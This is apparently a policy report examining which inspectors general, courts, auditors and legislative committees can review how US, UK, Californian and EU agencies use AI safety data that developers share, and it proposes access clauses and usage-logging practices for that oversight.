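The Commerce Department's inspector general, the GAO and the congressional committees responsible for Commerce can all review CAISI, but they would have trouble deciding what standards to apply. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that no statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, including its management of the testing agreements. An inspector general who suspected that CAISI had used a model for something other than testing would have to rely on those agreements. In May 2026 Commerce removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. These changes leave outsiders with less evidence to persuade a reviewer to investigate.

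The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill, would write the centre's role into law and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer adds that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon (now called the War Department). Such a move would also change which inspector general reviews the centre. At the Pentagon, the secretary can stop the inspector general's inquiries on national security grounds, a power that the commerce secretary does not have.

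The NSA has the most reviewers. Its own inspector general, the Pentagon's, the intelligence community's and both congressional intelligence committees can all ask what it did with a control incident report. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and the privacy board also oversee the NSA, but a report that OpenAI volunteers falls outside their jurisdiction, because the court covers certain surveillance and the board covers counterterrorism. If the NSA used a flaw from the report to hack a foreign ministry, it normally wouldn't need the court's approval, so the judges would have no reason to hear about it.

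The Super Intelligence Force has the largest gap in oversight because the White House has no inspector general. The force's four leaders each come from an agency with an inspector general, who can examine what that agency's staff do with its own files. If the intelligence director described the visa report to the trade commission's chair at a meeting, two inspectors general might each investigate one side of the conversation. If Emil Michael builds his reporting system on Pentagon computers, the Pentagon's inspector general can audit it, but if it runs on White House systems, nobody has a clear right to audit it.

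The GAO is a doubtful substitute. In 2002 it sued for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, but a federal judge dismissed the suit, ruling that the comptroller general had no standing. Congressional committees can ask the force for information, but the White House can claim executive privilege over its internal advice.

Congress could close part of the gap by requiring the four inspectors general to work together on the force. In 2020 it created a committee of inspectors general to track pandemic spending across departments. Other arrangements would leave the same gap. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites a New York Times report that officials were considering putting the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and the director of national intelligence in charge of vetting new models. The cyber director's office is part of the White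 House, so it also has no inspector general.

Britain's AISI belongs to the science and technology department, which answers to the National Audit Office and a House of Commons select committee. The Information Commissioner can act if AISI mishandles personal details in a transcript. The intelligence committee, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the tribunal mostly deal with the intelligence agencies and with powers such as interception, which AISI doesn't use when it tests a model by agreement. But Transformer reports that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and that a former GCHQ chief AI officer became AISI's interim director in September 2025. If AISI gave the cyber centre a transcript, the intelligence reviewers could examine what GCHQ did with it, but they would have much less authority to ask why AISI had sent it.

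In California, the State Auditor can examine the Office of Emergency Services, usually when a legislative committee asks, and the legislature can hold hearings. Their authority ends at the state's border, so once the office forwards a report to the FBI, only a federal body can review what the FBI does with it.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the bodies that supervise the Commission can also review the office. The European Ombudsman, whom the European Parliament elects, can investigate poor administration after a complaint or on her own initiative, but she can only recommend changes. The EU's courts can annul a decision or award damages to a company whose secrets the Commission disclosed unlawfully. The European Data Protection Supervisor can issue orders about personal data, and the Court of Auditors examines spending. The courts' remedies are binding, but a developer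 can't seek them if it never learns that its data was misused.

| Recipient | Bodies that can review its use of safety data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Commerce inspector general, GAO, congressional committees | No statute defines its role |
| NSA | Three inspectors general, both intelligence committees | The surveillance court and the privacy board cover little of this data |
| Super Intelligence Force | Members' own inspectors general, each for one agency; congressional committees | No inspector general for the force itself |
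| AISI | National Audit Office, a Commons committee, Information Commissioner | Intelligence reviewers can examine only what GCHQ receives |
| California Office of Emergency Services | State Auditor, legislature | No authority over federal agencies that receive a report |
| EU AI Office | Ombudsman, EU courts, data protection supervisor, Court of Auditors | Companies and third parties must know enough to complain |

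### American reviewers since January 2025

A body with jurisdiction may still be unable to use it if the people under review can remove its members. In the United States, the president runs the agencies and also appoints many of their reviewers, and in January 2025 Trump began removing reviewers.

On 24 January Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, by the Washington Examiner's count in *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. Officials sent them a two-sentence e-mail citing "changing priorities", according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed. Their departments then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Congress received neither the notice nor the reasons that the 2022 law required. The White House later called the inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats",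 Government Executive (2025) reports. Eight of them sued, including those of the State Department, which now has the visa report, and the Pentagon, where Emil Michael works.

On 24 September 2025, eight months after the dismissals, Judge Ana Reyes agreed that the president had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors general. She reasoned that they had lost 30 days in office and that, if she gave them their jobs back, the president could notify Congress and lawfully remove them a month later. She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which may still win the inspectors general money but will not let them finish their work.

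Meanwhile, between March and May 2025, Trump had nominated replacements for four of the eight plaintiffs, including Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, at the Labor Department. A company that thinks the administration has misused its safety data for political reasons may hesitate to complain to an inspector general whom the same president chose after firing the last one, even if the new one would investigate honestly.

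The privacy board lost most of its members in the same week. The Record reports that the White House told the three Democratic members to resign by 23 January or face dismissal. The White House then fired them, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, and an empty seat. With fewer than three members, the board could not start new inquiries or finalise recommendations.

Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered that both remain members and that the president could remove them only for cause. Six weeks later an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, suspended that order, reasoning in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that the law creating the board does not explicitly limit removal. Courts sometimes infer such a limit for bodies that decide cases, but this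 board only analyses what agencies do and advises the president and Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that the appeal then waited for the Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court decided the related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. It held, by six votes to three, that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure. On the same day, the court upheld the protections of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the bank's distinct history.

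*Slaughter* soon affected other bodies. A White House official cited it when the president fired two Democratic members of the Election Assistance Commission, which advises states on running elections (Scripps News, *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*). In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, which ended her challenge (Proskauer, *End Of The Line*, 2026).

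Review bodies may still be able to argue that *Slaughter* does not cover them. The court declined to define the limits of executive power, but it said that an agency uses such power when it carries out a law "against private parties". The privacy board does not regulate anyone. If Congress created a body that only examined agencies' use of safety data, and its statute protected members from removal, that protection might be easier to defend than a regulator's. If Congress also let the body order agencies to delete files or drop cases, the administration's lawyers would have a stronger argument that it exercises executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between letting a reviewer outside the courts give orders and protecting its members from removal.

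The argument over the existing board is about what Congress intended. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a lawyer for the two former members, Felten and LeBlanc, told an appeals panel that Congress had taken the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute. A victory for them would change little. The district court's order would have kept Felten in office until January 2026 at the latest, though LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028. With LeBlanc and Williams, the board would have two members, one short of a quorum, unless the Senate confirmed someone else.

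PCLOB still published its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) in April, as a staff report with Williams as the only board member on its title page. It supported the surveillance powers it examined. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The report's analysis may be sound, but nobody on the board could dissent from it. The damage may extend beyond the United States. In an interview with Just Security, LeBlanc mentioned European concern about an agreement on personal data that relies substantially on the board's independent reports. European officials might have the same concern when deciding whether to let the AI Office send American agencies an incident record.

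A 2021 law bars anyone from removing the director of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, without an advisory board's approval. Trump dismissed six of the board's seven members, leaving it without the quorum it needed to approve anything, so an appeals court ruled in November 2026 that officials had acted unlawfully when they tried to remove the director. TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director* reports that the judges also rejected a constitutional challenge to the law. For safety data, this suggests giving a multi-member body the job of approving something an agency wants. If the president empties such a body, the agency can't get its approval, whereas emptying the privacy board stopped the reviews and left the agencies free to carry on.

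### The argument over whether reviewers matter

Scholars disagreed about these bodies well before 2025. In her 2013 article *Protecting Rights from Within?*, law professor Shirin Sinnar examined how inspectors general reviewed counterterrorism work after September 11, 2001. She found that they could bring secret practices into public view and prompt agencies to change their procedures, but they did much less for the people the agencies had harmed and seldom held senior officials to account. Her findings suggest that an inspector general reviewing the use of safety data could establish that an agency had copied the visa report too widely and get it to tighten access. They give less reason to expect help for the university with the flawed server or a finding against a cabinet secretary.

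Margo Schlanger, who once ran the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, raises a different problem in her 2015 article *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap*. She argues that the NSA and its overseers put great effort into checking whether surveillance complies with the rules, but too little into asking whether a lawful programme is a good idea. She attributes this to lawyers and compliance staff being trained and rewarded to answer the legal question. Her criticism applies strongly to safety data. An auditor checking legality might clear the Super Intelligence Force simply because no written rule limits what it may do with a company's report. A useful reviewer would need authority to say that a permitted use was unwise or unfair.

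In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart explains why Congress oversees intelligence badly. Intelligence work wins members few votes, secrecy keeps them from taking credit, and few organised groups back home care about it. Term limits also push members off the House intelligence committee once they have learned the subject, and other committees control much of the money. AI may change some of these incentives. Frontier developers have lobbyists and employees in members' districts, so members may listen to their complaints. But organisations that appear in a developer's transcripts, or foreign users of software with a hidden flaw, have no such influence, and by Zegart's reasoning Congress will give them less attention.

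Jack Goldsmith, who led the office that advises the executive branch on legal questions under George W. Bush, is more favourable. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that after 2001 inspectors general, courts, Congress, journalists, advocacy groups and government lawyers together constrained the presidency more than its critics recognised. Each might be weak alone, but an inspector general's report could help a journalist, whose story could prompt a hearing or support a lawsuit. Officials who knew all these people were watching became more careful.

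Goldsmith's account depends on several of these bodies working at once, and events since 2025 have weakened two of them. The judges, the GAO and the committees remain, however, and a president cannot summarily dismiss them. His argument is also less convincing for safety data than for detention or wiretapping, because fewer people know that the data exists. A prisoner's lawyer and family know about the detention, but the only people who know about a transcript may be an agency's staff and a company that wants to stay on good terms with them. Sinnar and Goldsmith both credit inspectors general with bringing facts to light, and they differ mainly on how often those facts lead to anything more.

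### Matching the reviewer to the misuse

An inspector general is the best choice for reviewing a leak because she has investigators, can ask which employees opened the file, and can refer a suspect to prosecutors. If the file passed through several agencies, their inspectors general would have to coordinate, and any of them might assume that the leak came from another agency.

A judge is better placed to deal with improper enforcement. The company knows that an agency has brought a case against it, has lawyers, and can show the court the terms on which it shared the information. Its argument would be much weaker without written terms. It would also be weaker if prosecutors had used the incident record only to learn which engineers to interview and then built the case from new evidence, though an inspector general could still investigate how they obtained the record.

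Political or commercial pressure is the hardest to assign to a reviewing body, because the person applying it may be senior enough to have the inspector general dismissed. A congressional committee can question such a person in public, and an opposition member can raise the matter even when the majority won't issue a subpoena. But that works only if the company is willing to talk. The GAO can help more narrowly by examining whether an agency followed the rules when it awarded or cancelled a contract.

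A standing body that can inspect without waiting for a complaint should review the offensive use of vulnerabilities, because the people at risk will never learn of the flaw. Britain has something close to this in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees how GCHQ decides whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret. In the United States, an interagency group of officials makes the equivalent decision without an outside reviewer, so the review would fall to the NSA's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees.

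Any such body would need staff who can read an evaluation transcript and recognise a usable flaw. Hatheway notes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The body would probably have to hire former employees of the developers and keep them away from their former employers' files. It might also need to protect them from political interference. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began leading CAISI. Transformer says people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

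Reviewing how agencies pass data to one another requires a body that can follow a file between departments. Canada's NSIRA can do this when the activity concerns national security, whether the file is in a standards office or a spy agency. The GAO is the closest American equivalent, although intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests. Without such a body, the Commerce inspector general could establish whether CAISI sent OpenAI's evaluation results to the NSA, but would have to rely on the NSA's inspector general to find out what the NSA did with them.

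A single independent reviewer is a poor choice for investigating any of the five, since one person with a small staff can't search several agencies' systems. But such a reviewer could be useful early on, while the Super Intelligence Force is still deciding how companies should report incidents. A respected lawyer with clearance could spend the Force's first year reading the reports and the officials' correspondence, then tell Congress which uses had caused trouble. A permanent body would take longer to create, and by then Congress would know better what to ask it to do.

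## Secure the reviewer's access to the records

A reviewer with authority over an agency still has to obtain its records, and other offices may hold some of them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results seem to have had little influence. Commerce formally made the decision, but the outcome depended on a contest among the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, the commerce secretary. A reviewer who wanted to know whether any of them had used Anthropic's test data against the company would find only part of the answer in Commerce's records.

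### What the reviewer needs to see

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's original submission | What officials received, with any conditions or later corrections | The receiving agency and the developer |
| The sharing agreement, with amendments and cover letters | Which uses the terms allowed on a given day | The agency's lawyers and the developer |
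| Access logs | Who opened the data, and when | The agency's IT staff or contractor; the developer, if tests run on its servers |
| Onward transfers | Which other offices had the data | The sender and each recipient |
| Briefing papers | How officials described the data to senior people | The office that wrote them and the office that received them, sometimes the White House |
| Decisions the data informed | Whether an agency acted on the data | The deciding agency, such as Commerce for export controls or the Pentagon for its contracts |

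The reviewer should ask both the developer and the agency for their copies of the submission. If Anthropic's copy of the visa report has a cover letter limiting its use and the State Department's copy does not, someone has separated the letter from the report.

Briefing papers matter because officials can use safety data without opening the file. A log might show that one analyst read a transcript, but not that a dozen people received its main findings in a paper she wrote. The record of a decision may not mention the data, so the reviewer would have to compare dates and drafts and ask the officials involved what they had read.

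### How the FBI narrowed "all records"

The Inspector General Act of 1978 authorised inspectors general to see "all records" available to their agencies that related to the programmes they oversee. In *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, Horowitz (2015), the Justice Department's inspector general, told the Senate that the department did not question this right until 2010. Before then, he said, his office had seen some of the department's most sensitive files, including those on the spies Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames.

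In 2010 and 2011, FBI lawyers decided that the office was not entitled to material from grand juries, wiretaps and certain credit records. They also listed about ten other categories that they thought the FBI might have to withhold, including information subject to non-disclosure agreements and memoranda of understanding. Much of what developers now give CAISSI would fall into that category.

The inspector general eventually got the records he needed in each disputed review, but they sometimes came months late, and he usually had to raise the matter with senior officials himself. Under the department's procedure, the attorney general or the deputy could release material in the three main categories only after deciding that the review would help them manage the department. An inspector general reviewing a decision by those two officials would have had to persuade them that his review was useful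 to them.

Perkins and Uriarte (2015), testifying for the FBI and the Justice Department, said that the bureau now consistently delivered documents before the deadline. For one request that the inspector general had reported to Congress, he had all the e-mails, but the FBI was still processing 1,325 attachments. Perkins also told senators that the bureau had provided nearly 400,000 pages and 136,000 e-mails in a year. POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the restrictions, reports in *All Means All* that Senator Charles Grassley replied that those figures "don't equal A-L-L". His point applies to safety data, because an official may send a transcript as an attachment to a two-line e-mail. A reviewer who has only the e-mail knows that a transfer took place but not what the official sent.

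In December 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to deny its inspector general timely access to records. The FBI did not change its legal position, and the inspector general reported to Congress four failures to comply. The deputy attorney general had already asked the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies normally treat as binding, to settle the question.

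In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel largely sided with the FBI. It reasoned in *The Department of Justice Inspector General's Access to Information* (2015) that a general right of access does not override a specific secrecy law unless Congress clearly says so. Exceptions in the secrecy laws still allowed the department to share the disputed material in most cases. But Horowitz objected that department employees would now decide each time whether an exception applied. He also said preliminary research had found more than 1,000 laws restricting disclosure, any of which another agency might cite.

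In early 2015 the Commerce Department's inspector general's office began to audit how well the International Trade Administration, a Commerce agency, decided trade cases. The auditors asked for confidential business information that companies had supplied. Commerce officials worried that handing it over would break the Tariff Act and expose the department to criminal penalties under the Trade Secrets Act. The office gave up the audit after two months, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2015). This is the closest precedent for a review of CAISI, which belongs to the same department, holds confidential company data and is also subject to the Trade Secrets Act.

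Congress restored the right with the *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*, which entitles inspectors general to timely access to their agency's records "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The only general exception is a statute that expressly mentions the inspector general and limits her access. The Trade Secrets Act does not mention inspectors general, so Commerce could no longer rely on it. A non-disclosure agreement does not qualify either, because it is not a statute. Inspectors general must also tell Congress in their regular reports when an agency has restricted or significantly delayed their access.

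The Act has a separate rule for grand jury material. When an inspector general outside the Justice Department requests it, the attorney general has 15 days to decide and may refuse on five grounds, including significant harm to American trade or economic interests. An official could try to use this rule to withhold a developer's incident record that prosecutors had put before a grand jury, but the copy in the agency's own files should remain available.

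The auditors have since gone back to the International Trade Administration. Striner-Brown (2025), in *Audit of the International Trade Administration's Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Verification Process*, announced an audit of whether the agency's checks make foreign companies and governments comply with US trade law. That suggests the auditors no longer consider the subject closed, though it matters more whether they get the companies' data. The 2016 Act helps only inspectors general, so the GAO, congressional committees and reviewers abroad depend on other laws.

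### When an agency head can stop the inquiry

The heads of the Pentagon and the Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments could already stop certain inquiries to protect sensitive information. The 2016 Act let them deny access to that information as well, and gave the energy secretary a similar power over nuclear secrets and intelligence. The attorney general's power covers open investigations, undercover operations and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. An attorney general could plausibly argue that the last category includes an unreleased model's ability to break into computer networks.

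Under a separate law, the director of national intelligence can stop an inquiry by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests. The director, Jay Clayton, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so he can veto inquiries by one of the few reviewers who could examine how his own office uses the force's data. The defense secretary has a similar veto and the commerce secretary doesn't, so it matters where the government keeps incident reports. If Emil Michael built his reporting system on Pentagon computers and it held the only federal copy of the reports, the defense secretary could keep the Pentagon's inspector general from seeing them, and the Commerce inspector general might have no copy to request.

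Congress must at least be told about these vetoes. In the FBI dispute, the attorney general apparently never used his. Horowitz attached a 2014 letter to his testimony in which the federal council of inspectors general said it understood that the attorney general had not done so. The FBI instead relied on secrecy laws, which had no such reporting requirement, and the dispute went on for years. A reviewer who is refused records should therefore ask in writing whether the agency head is using the veto. If so, Congress will hear the reasons, and otherwise the agency will need another legal ground, of which few remain for refusing an inspector general.

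### The third-party rule in practice

Intelligence agencies share secrets on the understanding that the recipient will not pass them on without the supplier's consent. This third-party rule encourages foreign services to share, but it obstructs review when an agency treats its own overseers as third parties.

A German parliamentary committee investigating NSA surveillance asked for the search terms that the NSA had given to the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, to run on its systems. The government, which the committee was also investigating, refused because the United States had not consented. It instead appointed a former federal judge, Kurt Graulich, to read the list and report to the committee. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal, finding that the government's interest in cooperating with foreign services outweighed the committee's interest in seeing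 the list, so the committee had to rely on Graulich's report.

The same court ruled differently in May 2020, in a case that journalists and Reporters Without Borders had brought against the BND's surveillance abroad. It held that the BND must respect fundamental rights when it monitors foreigners in other countries, that independent bodies must be able to check its work, and that the law must ensure the third-party rule does not obstruct those bodies. The judges noted that the rule rests on agreements between services, which Germany could negotiate differently so that its partners no longer regarded the reviewers as third parties. Parliament then created the Independent Control Council. But the ruling concerned expert reviewers under strict secrecy, so it does not guarantee that a committee of politicians would now see the list.

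Canada's law entitles NSIRA to any information a department holds, including material from foreign partners, except cabinet confidences. Agencies could still argue about how to provide it. In its annual reports from the early 2020s, NSIRA complained of delays and limited direct access at the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency. When an agency's staff search the files for the reviewers, the reviewers have to trust them to find the embarrassing documents. If a document doesn't turn up, the reviewers can't tell whether it doesn't exist or nobody looked for it.

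AISI and CAISSI share research and testing under a memorandum of understanding, so the same disputes could arise over AI. If AISI sent CAISSI its results for a British company's model, the Commerce Department's inspector general could read them over AISI's objection, because the 2016 Act covers any relevant material available to the department. AISI might then stop sending results. Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 lets ministers keep information from the Intelligence and Security Committee if the foreign government that supplied it objects. If GCHQ obtained CAISSI's results, ministers could therefore withhold them from the committee if the US government objected. The two governments could avoid these disputes by naming each other's reviewers as permitted readers before exchanging anything.

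### Confidentiality terms and legal privilege

Like a foreign intelligence service, a developer supplies secrets by agreement and may stop if it dislikes what happens to them. Its agreement might limit disclosure to "CAISI staff who need the information". That wording can't override the Commerce inspector general's right of access, but an official could cite it to withhold records while lawyers argue for weeks. The GAO and congressional committees would have a harder time getting the records because the 2016 Act doesn't apply to them.

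Legal privilege affects what the agency receives. When a company's lawyers direct an investigation into an incident, their report may be privileged. Most US appeals courts have held that a company can't share such a report with the government and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. The company therefore has good reason to send a short factual account and keep the analysis to itself. Congress addressed this problem for cyber incidents in CIRCIA, a 2022 law under which reporting does not waive privilege. The voluntary channels for AI incidents have no such protection, and a contract between a developer and CAISI can't provide it, because the contract would not bind other parties who sue the developer.

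As a result, a reviewer may lack the information to tell whether an agency misunderstood an incident. Suppose CAISSI told the White House that a company had been careless, but the company had blamed a contractor's faulty software in a privileged report. The reviewer would need the company's permission to read that report. A company that thinks the agency treated it unfairly might agree, but one with something to hide probably would not.

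Agencies also claim privileges for legal advice and internal discussion. These should not stop an inspector general from reading a record, but they can delay publication of her findings. In *The Department Is Actively Preventing OIG from Completing an Evaluation*, Gustafson (2020), the Commerce Department's inspector general, complained to the secretary that the department was claiming "amorphous and generalized privileges" over a finished evaluation. The department had not marked the passages concerned, so she could not release it. A reviewer of CAISSI could reduce the problem by having the centre mark privileged passages as it hands over each record, before anyone knows what the review will find.

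### Records held by the president's staff

The reviewer's access to the records is much harder to secure if CAISSI answers to the White House. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, reports that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed Commerce official said the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross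 six months earlier to co-manage the centre. The two stories may describe the same arrangement at different stages.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI closer to the president, and some people told the Associated Press that the move might bring the centre more prominence and money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. But critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry.

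Informal reporting is particularly hard to review. A formal transfer would produce documents showing who works for whom. But if a CAISI official phones Kratsios's staff to say that an unreleased model can break into banks, Commerce may have no record of the call, and any notes would be at the White House.

The Commerce inspector general's office can read what CAISSI staff send from Commerce accounts and can question them while they work for the department. If the three officials went to the White House on loan, they would probably remain Commerce employees, and the office could still question them. It would lose most of its authority over them if they joined the White House payroll. In either case, it has no right to Kratsios's own files. The office had no confirmed leader in spring 2026, when Duane Townsend signed Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) as "Performing the Duties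 of Inspector General". An unconfirmed leader may be reluctant to start a dispute with the president's staff.

The GAO's legal position is slightly better than when it lost its case over Dick Cheney's energy task force, because Congress confirmed in 2017 that the GAO may sue for agency records. But the president or the budget director can still block a suit by certifying that certain sensitive records should stay secret. Congressional committees may have more success with Kratsios and Cairncross than with the president's personal aides, because both men hold posts that require Senate confirmation, and officials in such posts customarily testify. They could still refuse to discuss advice they had given the president.

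Journalists might have a stronger claim than the inspector general to some of these papers. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), an appeals court held that the predecessor of Kratsios's office was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act because it did more than advise the president. His office therefore has to answer public requests, although the trade secrets exemption would exclude much of what a developer had sent.

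The Super Intelligence Force may fall outside that law. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the same court held that a presidential task force of senior officials was not an agency because it lacked substantial independent authority. A requester could answer that the force has told companies they must report incidents, which is more than advising the president. If a court agreed, the public could request the force's records. Otherwise, the Presidential Records Act would probably apply to the papers of its White House staff, and the public could not request those until at least five years after the president left office.

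Commerce could reduce the gap without anyone's permission. It could require CAISI staff to write a short note after each conversation with the White House about a developer's data, and to keep a copy at Commerce of anything they send. A reviewer would then know what the White House had received and whom to ask, though not what the White House did next.

### Clauses for a sharing agreement

A developer has the most influence before it hands over a model, so it should settle the reviewer's access then. The four clauses below are drafted for CAISSI ("the Centre") and would need only small changes for AISI.

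> The Developer consents to the Centre giving the Developer's information to any inspector general, audit office or legislative committee with authority over the Centre or over any later recipient of the information. These bodies are not third parties under this agreement. They must protect the information as carefully as the Centre does.

The clause describes reviewers by function because Congress might move CAISSI to another department. Developers will probably worry most about congressional committees, whose members have political reasons to leak. As a compromise, cleared committee staff could read the material at CAISSI without taking copies. The agreement should also forbid CAISSI from passing data to any office, including one in the White House, that has not accepted the clause in writing. CAISSI could not easily enforce this against the president's staff, but its officials would have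 a reason to refuse informal requests, and the developer could object to a clear breach.

> The Centre will give reviewers read-only access to every system that holds the Developer's information or records how that information is used. If tests run on the Developer's systems, the Developer will keep its records of those tests for three years and give the records to reviewers on request.

Direct access lets reviewers search the records themselves, which NSIRA struggled to do in Canada. It should include building-entry records, which can show who was present when a tester demonstrated a model. In 2015, Commerce's acting inspector general reported that his office had been blocked from getting entry data for the Census Bureau's headquarters. The 2016 Act also exempts inspectors general from the Privacy Act's rules on matching databases, so they can more easily compare such records with staff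 lists.

Every extra account is another possible source of a leak, so the reviewers' accounts should give access to records of the model's use but not to the model itself. The Centre may not want the developer to see what its testers asked during classified tests. It would then have to run the model on its own computers and keep the records there.

> Within 60 days of signing, the Centre will arrange clearances for at least three technical staff whom the reviewer nominates. Officials whose work is under review will take no part in the clearance decisions. The Developer may object to a nominee only over a conflict of interest.

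An inspector general's lawyers may already have clearances, but the engineers who can interpret a transcript may not, and clearing them can take months. Courts seldom review a decision to refuse clearance, so an agency could delay an inquiry by refusing to clear the only person who understands the evidence. Commerce would have to get the agencies that issue clearances to accept the deadline. Staff who read only unclassified company records could start sooner, after signing a confidentiality agreement.

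> The Centre will produce the submission, the agreement and the logs within five working days of a request, and all other records, with their attachments, within fifteen. If it withholds a record, it will identify the record, the legal ground and the official who made the decision. The reviewer may send that statement to Congress.

The mention of attachments comes from the FBI dispute, and naming an official discourages the vague refusals that Gustafson complained about. A small centre could meet the deadline if reviewers had already found most of the records themselves. IT staff should also preserve the relevant accounts as soon as a request arrives, preferably before the people under review hear of it. In a 2015 investigation, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that a senior official had failed to comply with its order to preserve evidence.

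If CAISSI missed the deadline, the developer could suspend further submissions. But a company that wanted federal contracts might prefer not to, and one that was at fault might welcome the delay. Congress could make the clause more reliable by writing the deadline into CAISSI's statute and requiring the centre to report each missed deadline to the committees that oversee it.

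## Log each use and test the logs by sampling

A reviewer who can read all of an agency's records will learn little if nobody recorded how officials used the data. Suppose 40 people in three departments have read Anthropic's report on the visa applications. The reviewer needs to know who they were, why each one opened it and what happened to their copies. The agency has to log this information from the first time someone opens the file, because people forget their reasons within months.

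### What each entry should contain

The system that holds safety data should log each use of the data, recording at least the person, the time, the file and the stated purpose. The entry has to name an individual, because a shared account called "testing team" would hide which tester copied a file. It also has to give the version of the file, or the reviewer can't tell whether an official relied on a company's first estimate or its later correction. If someone runs a model, the system should also keep their instructions and the model's answers. An entry that says only "ran the model for two hours" could describe a test of whether the model can find flaws in banking software, or a search for flaws to exploit.

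An entry for the visa report might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Employee 4471, website security, State Department |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:42 to 10:05 |
| File | Visa report, version 2, copy 7 |
| Action | Read on screen; downloaded the timeline |
| Purpose | See whether our other public forms accept applications from automated agents |
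| Permission relied on | Company's cover letter: securing department websites |

The purpose is the hardest log field to get right, as the FBI found with its searches of surveillance data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan for controversial spy tool* (2026) reports nearly 350,000 targets a year. Some targets write to Americans, so FBI staff can search the collected messages for an American's name, phone number or e-mail address.

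In 2019 the FBI began asking staff to justify each search for an American, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Staff could pick a reason from a menu, and the surveillance court doubted that this amounted to a statement of facts. In autumn 2021 the FBI made staff type the facts instead, but the system prompted them only after the search had run, and some found ways to read the results without giving a reason. Since September 2023 the system has prompted staff before running the search.

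An agency that holds safety data could start with the FBI's final version. If an official types "national security", the reviewer has nothing to check, but the purpose in the table would let her find out whether he works on public forms and whether anyone tested them afterwards.

### Copies, transfers and marks

The log doesn't cover what happens to a file after someone downloads it, so the agency also needs a register that numbers each copy and shows who holds it, who sent it, what the holder may do with it and when the holder destroyed it. If the State Department sends copy 7 to the Justice Department, the register should show who approved the transfer and why. The Justice Department should then keep its own log and register so that the copy can still be traced.

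If each reader's copy of the report is marked differently, the marks can help show whose copy a newspaper excerpt came from. The simplest mark is the reader's name printed across each page, which discourages careless sharing but is easy to crop out. A hidden mark is harder to remove. Suppose the system finds ten places in the report's summary where either of two wordings would do, such as "about" or "roughly", and gives each reader a different combination. Ten two-way choices produce 1,024 versions. If a newspaper quotes six of those places, only one version in 64 will match the quotes, which among 40 readers would usually leave one or two suspects.

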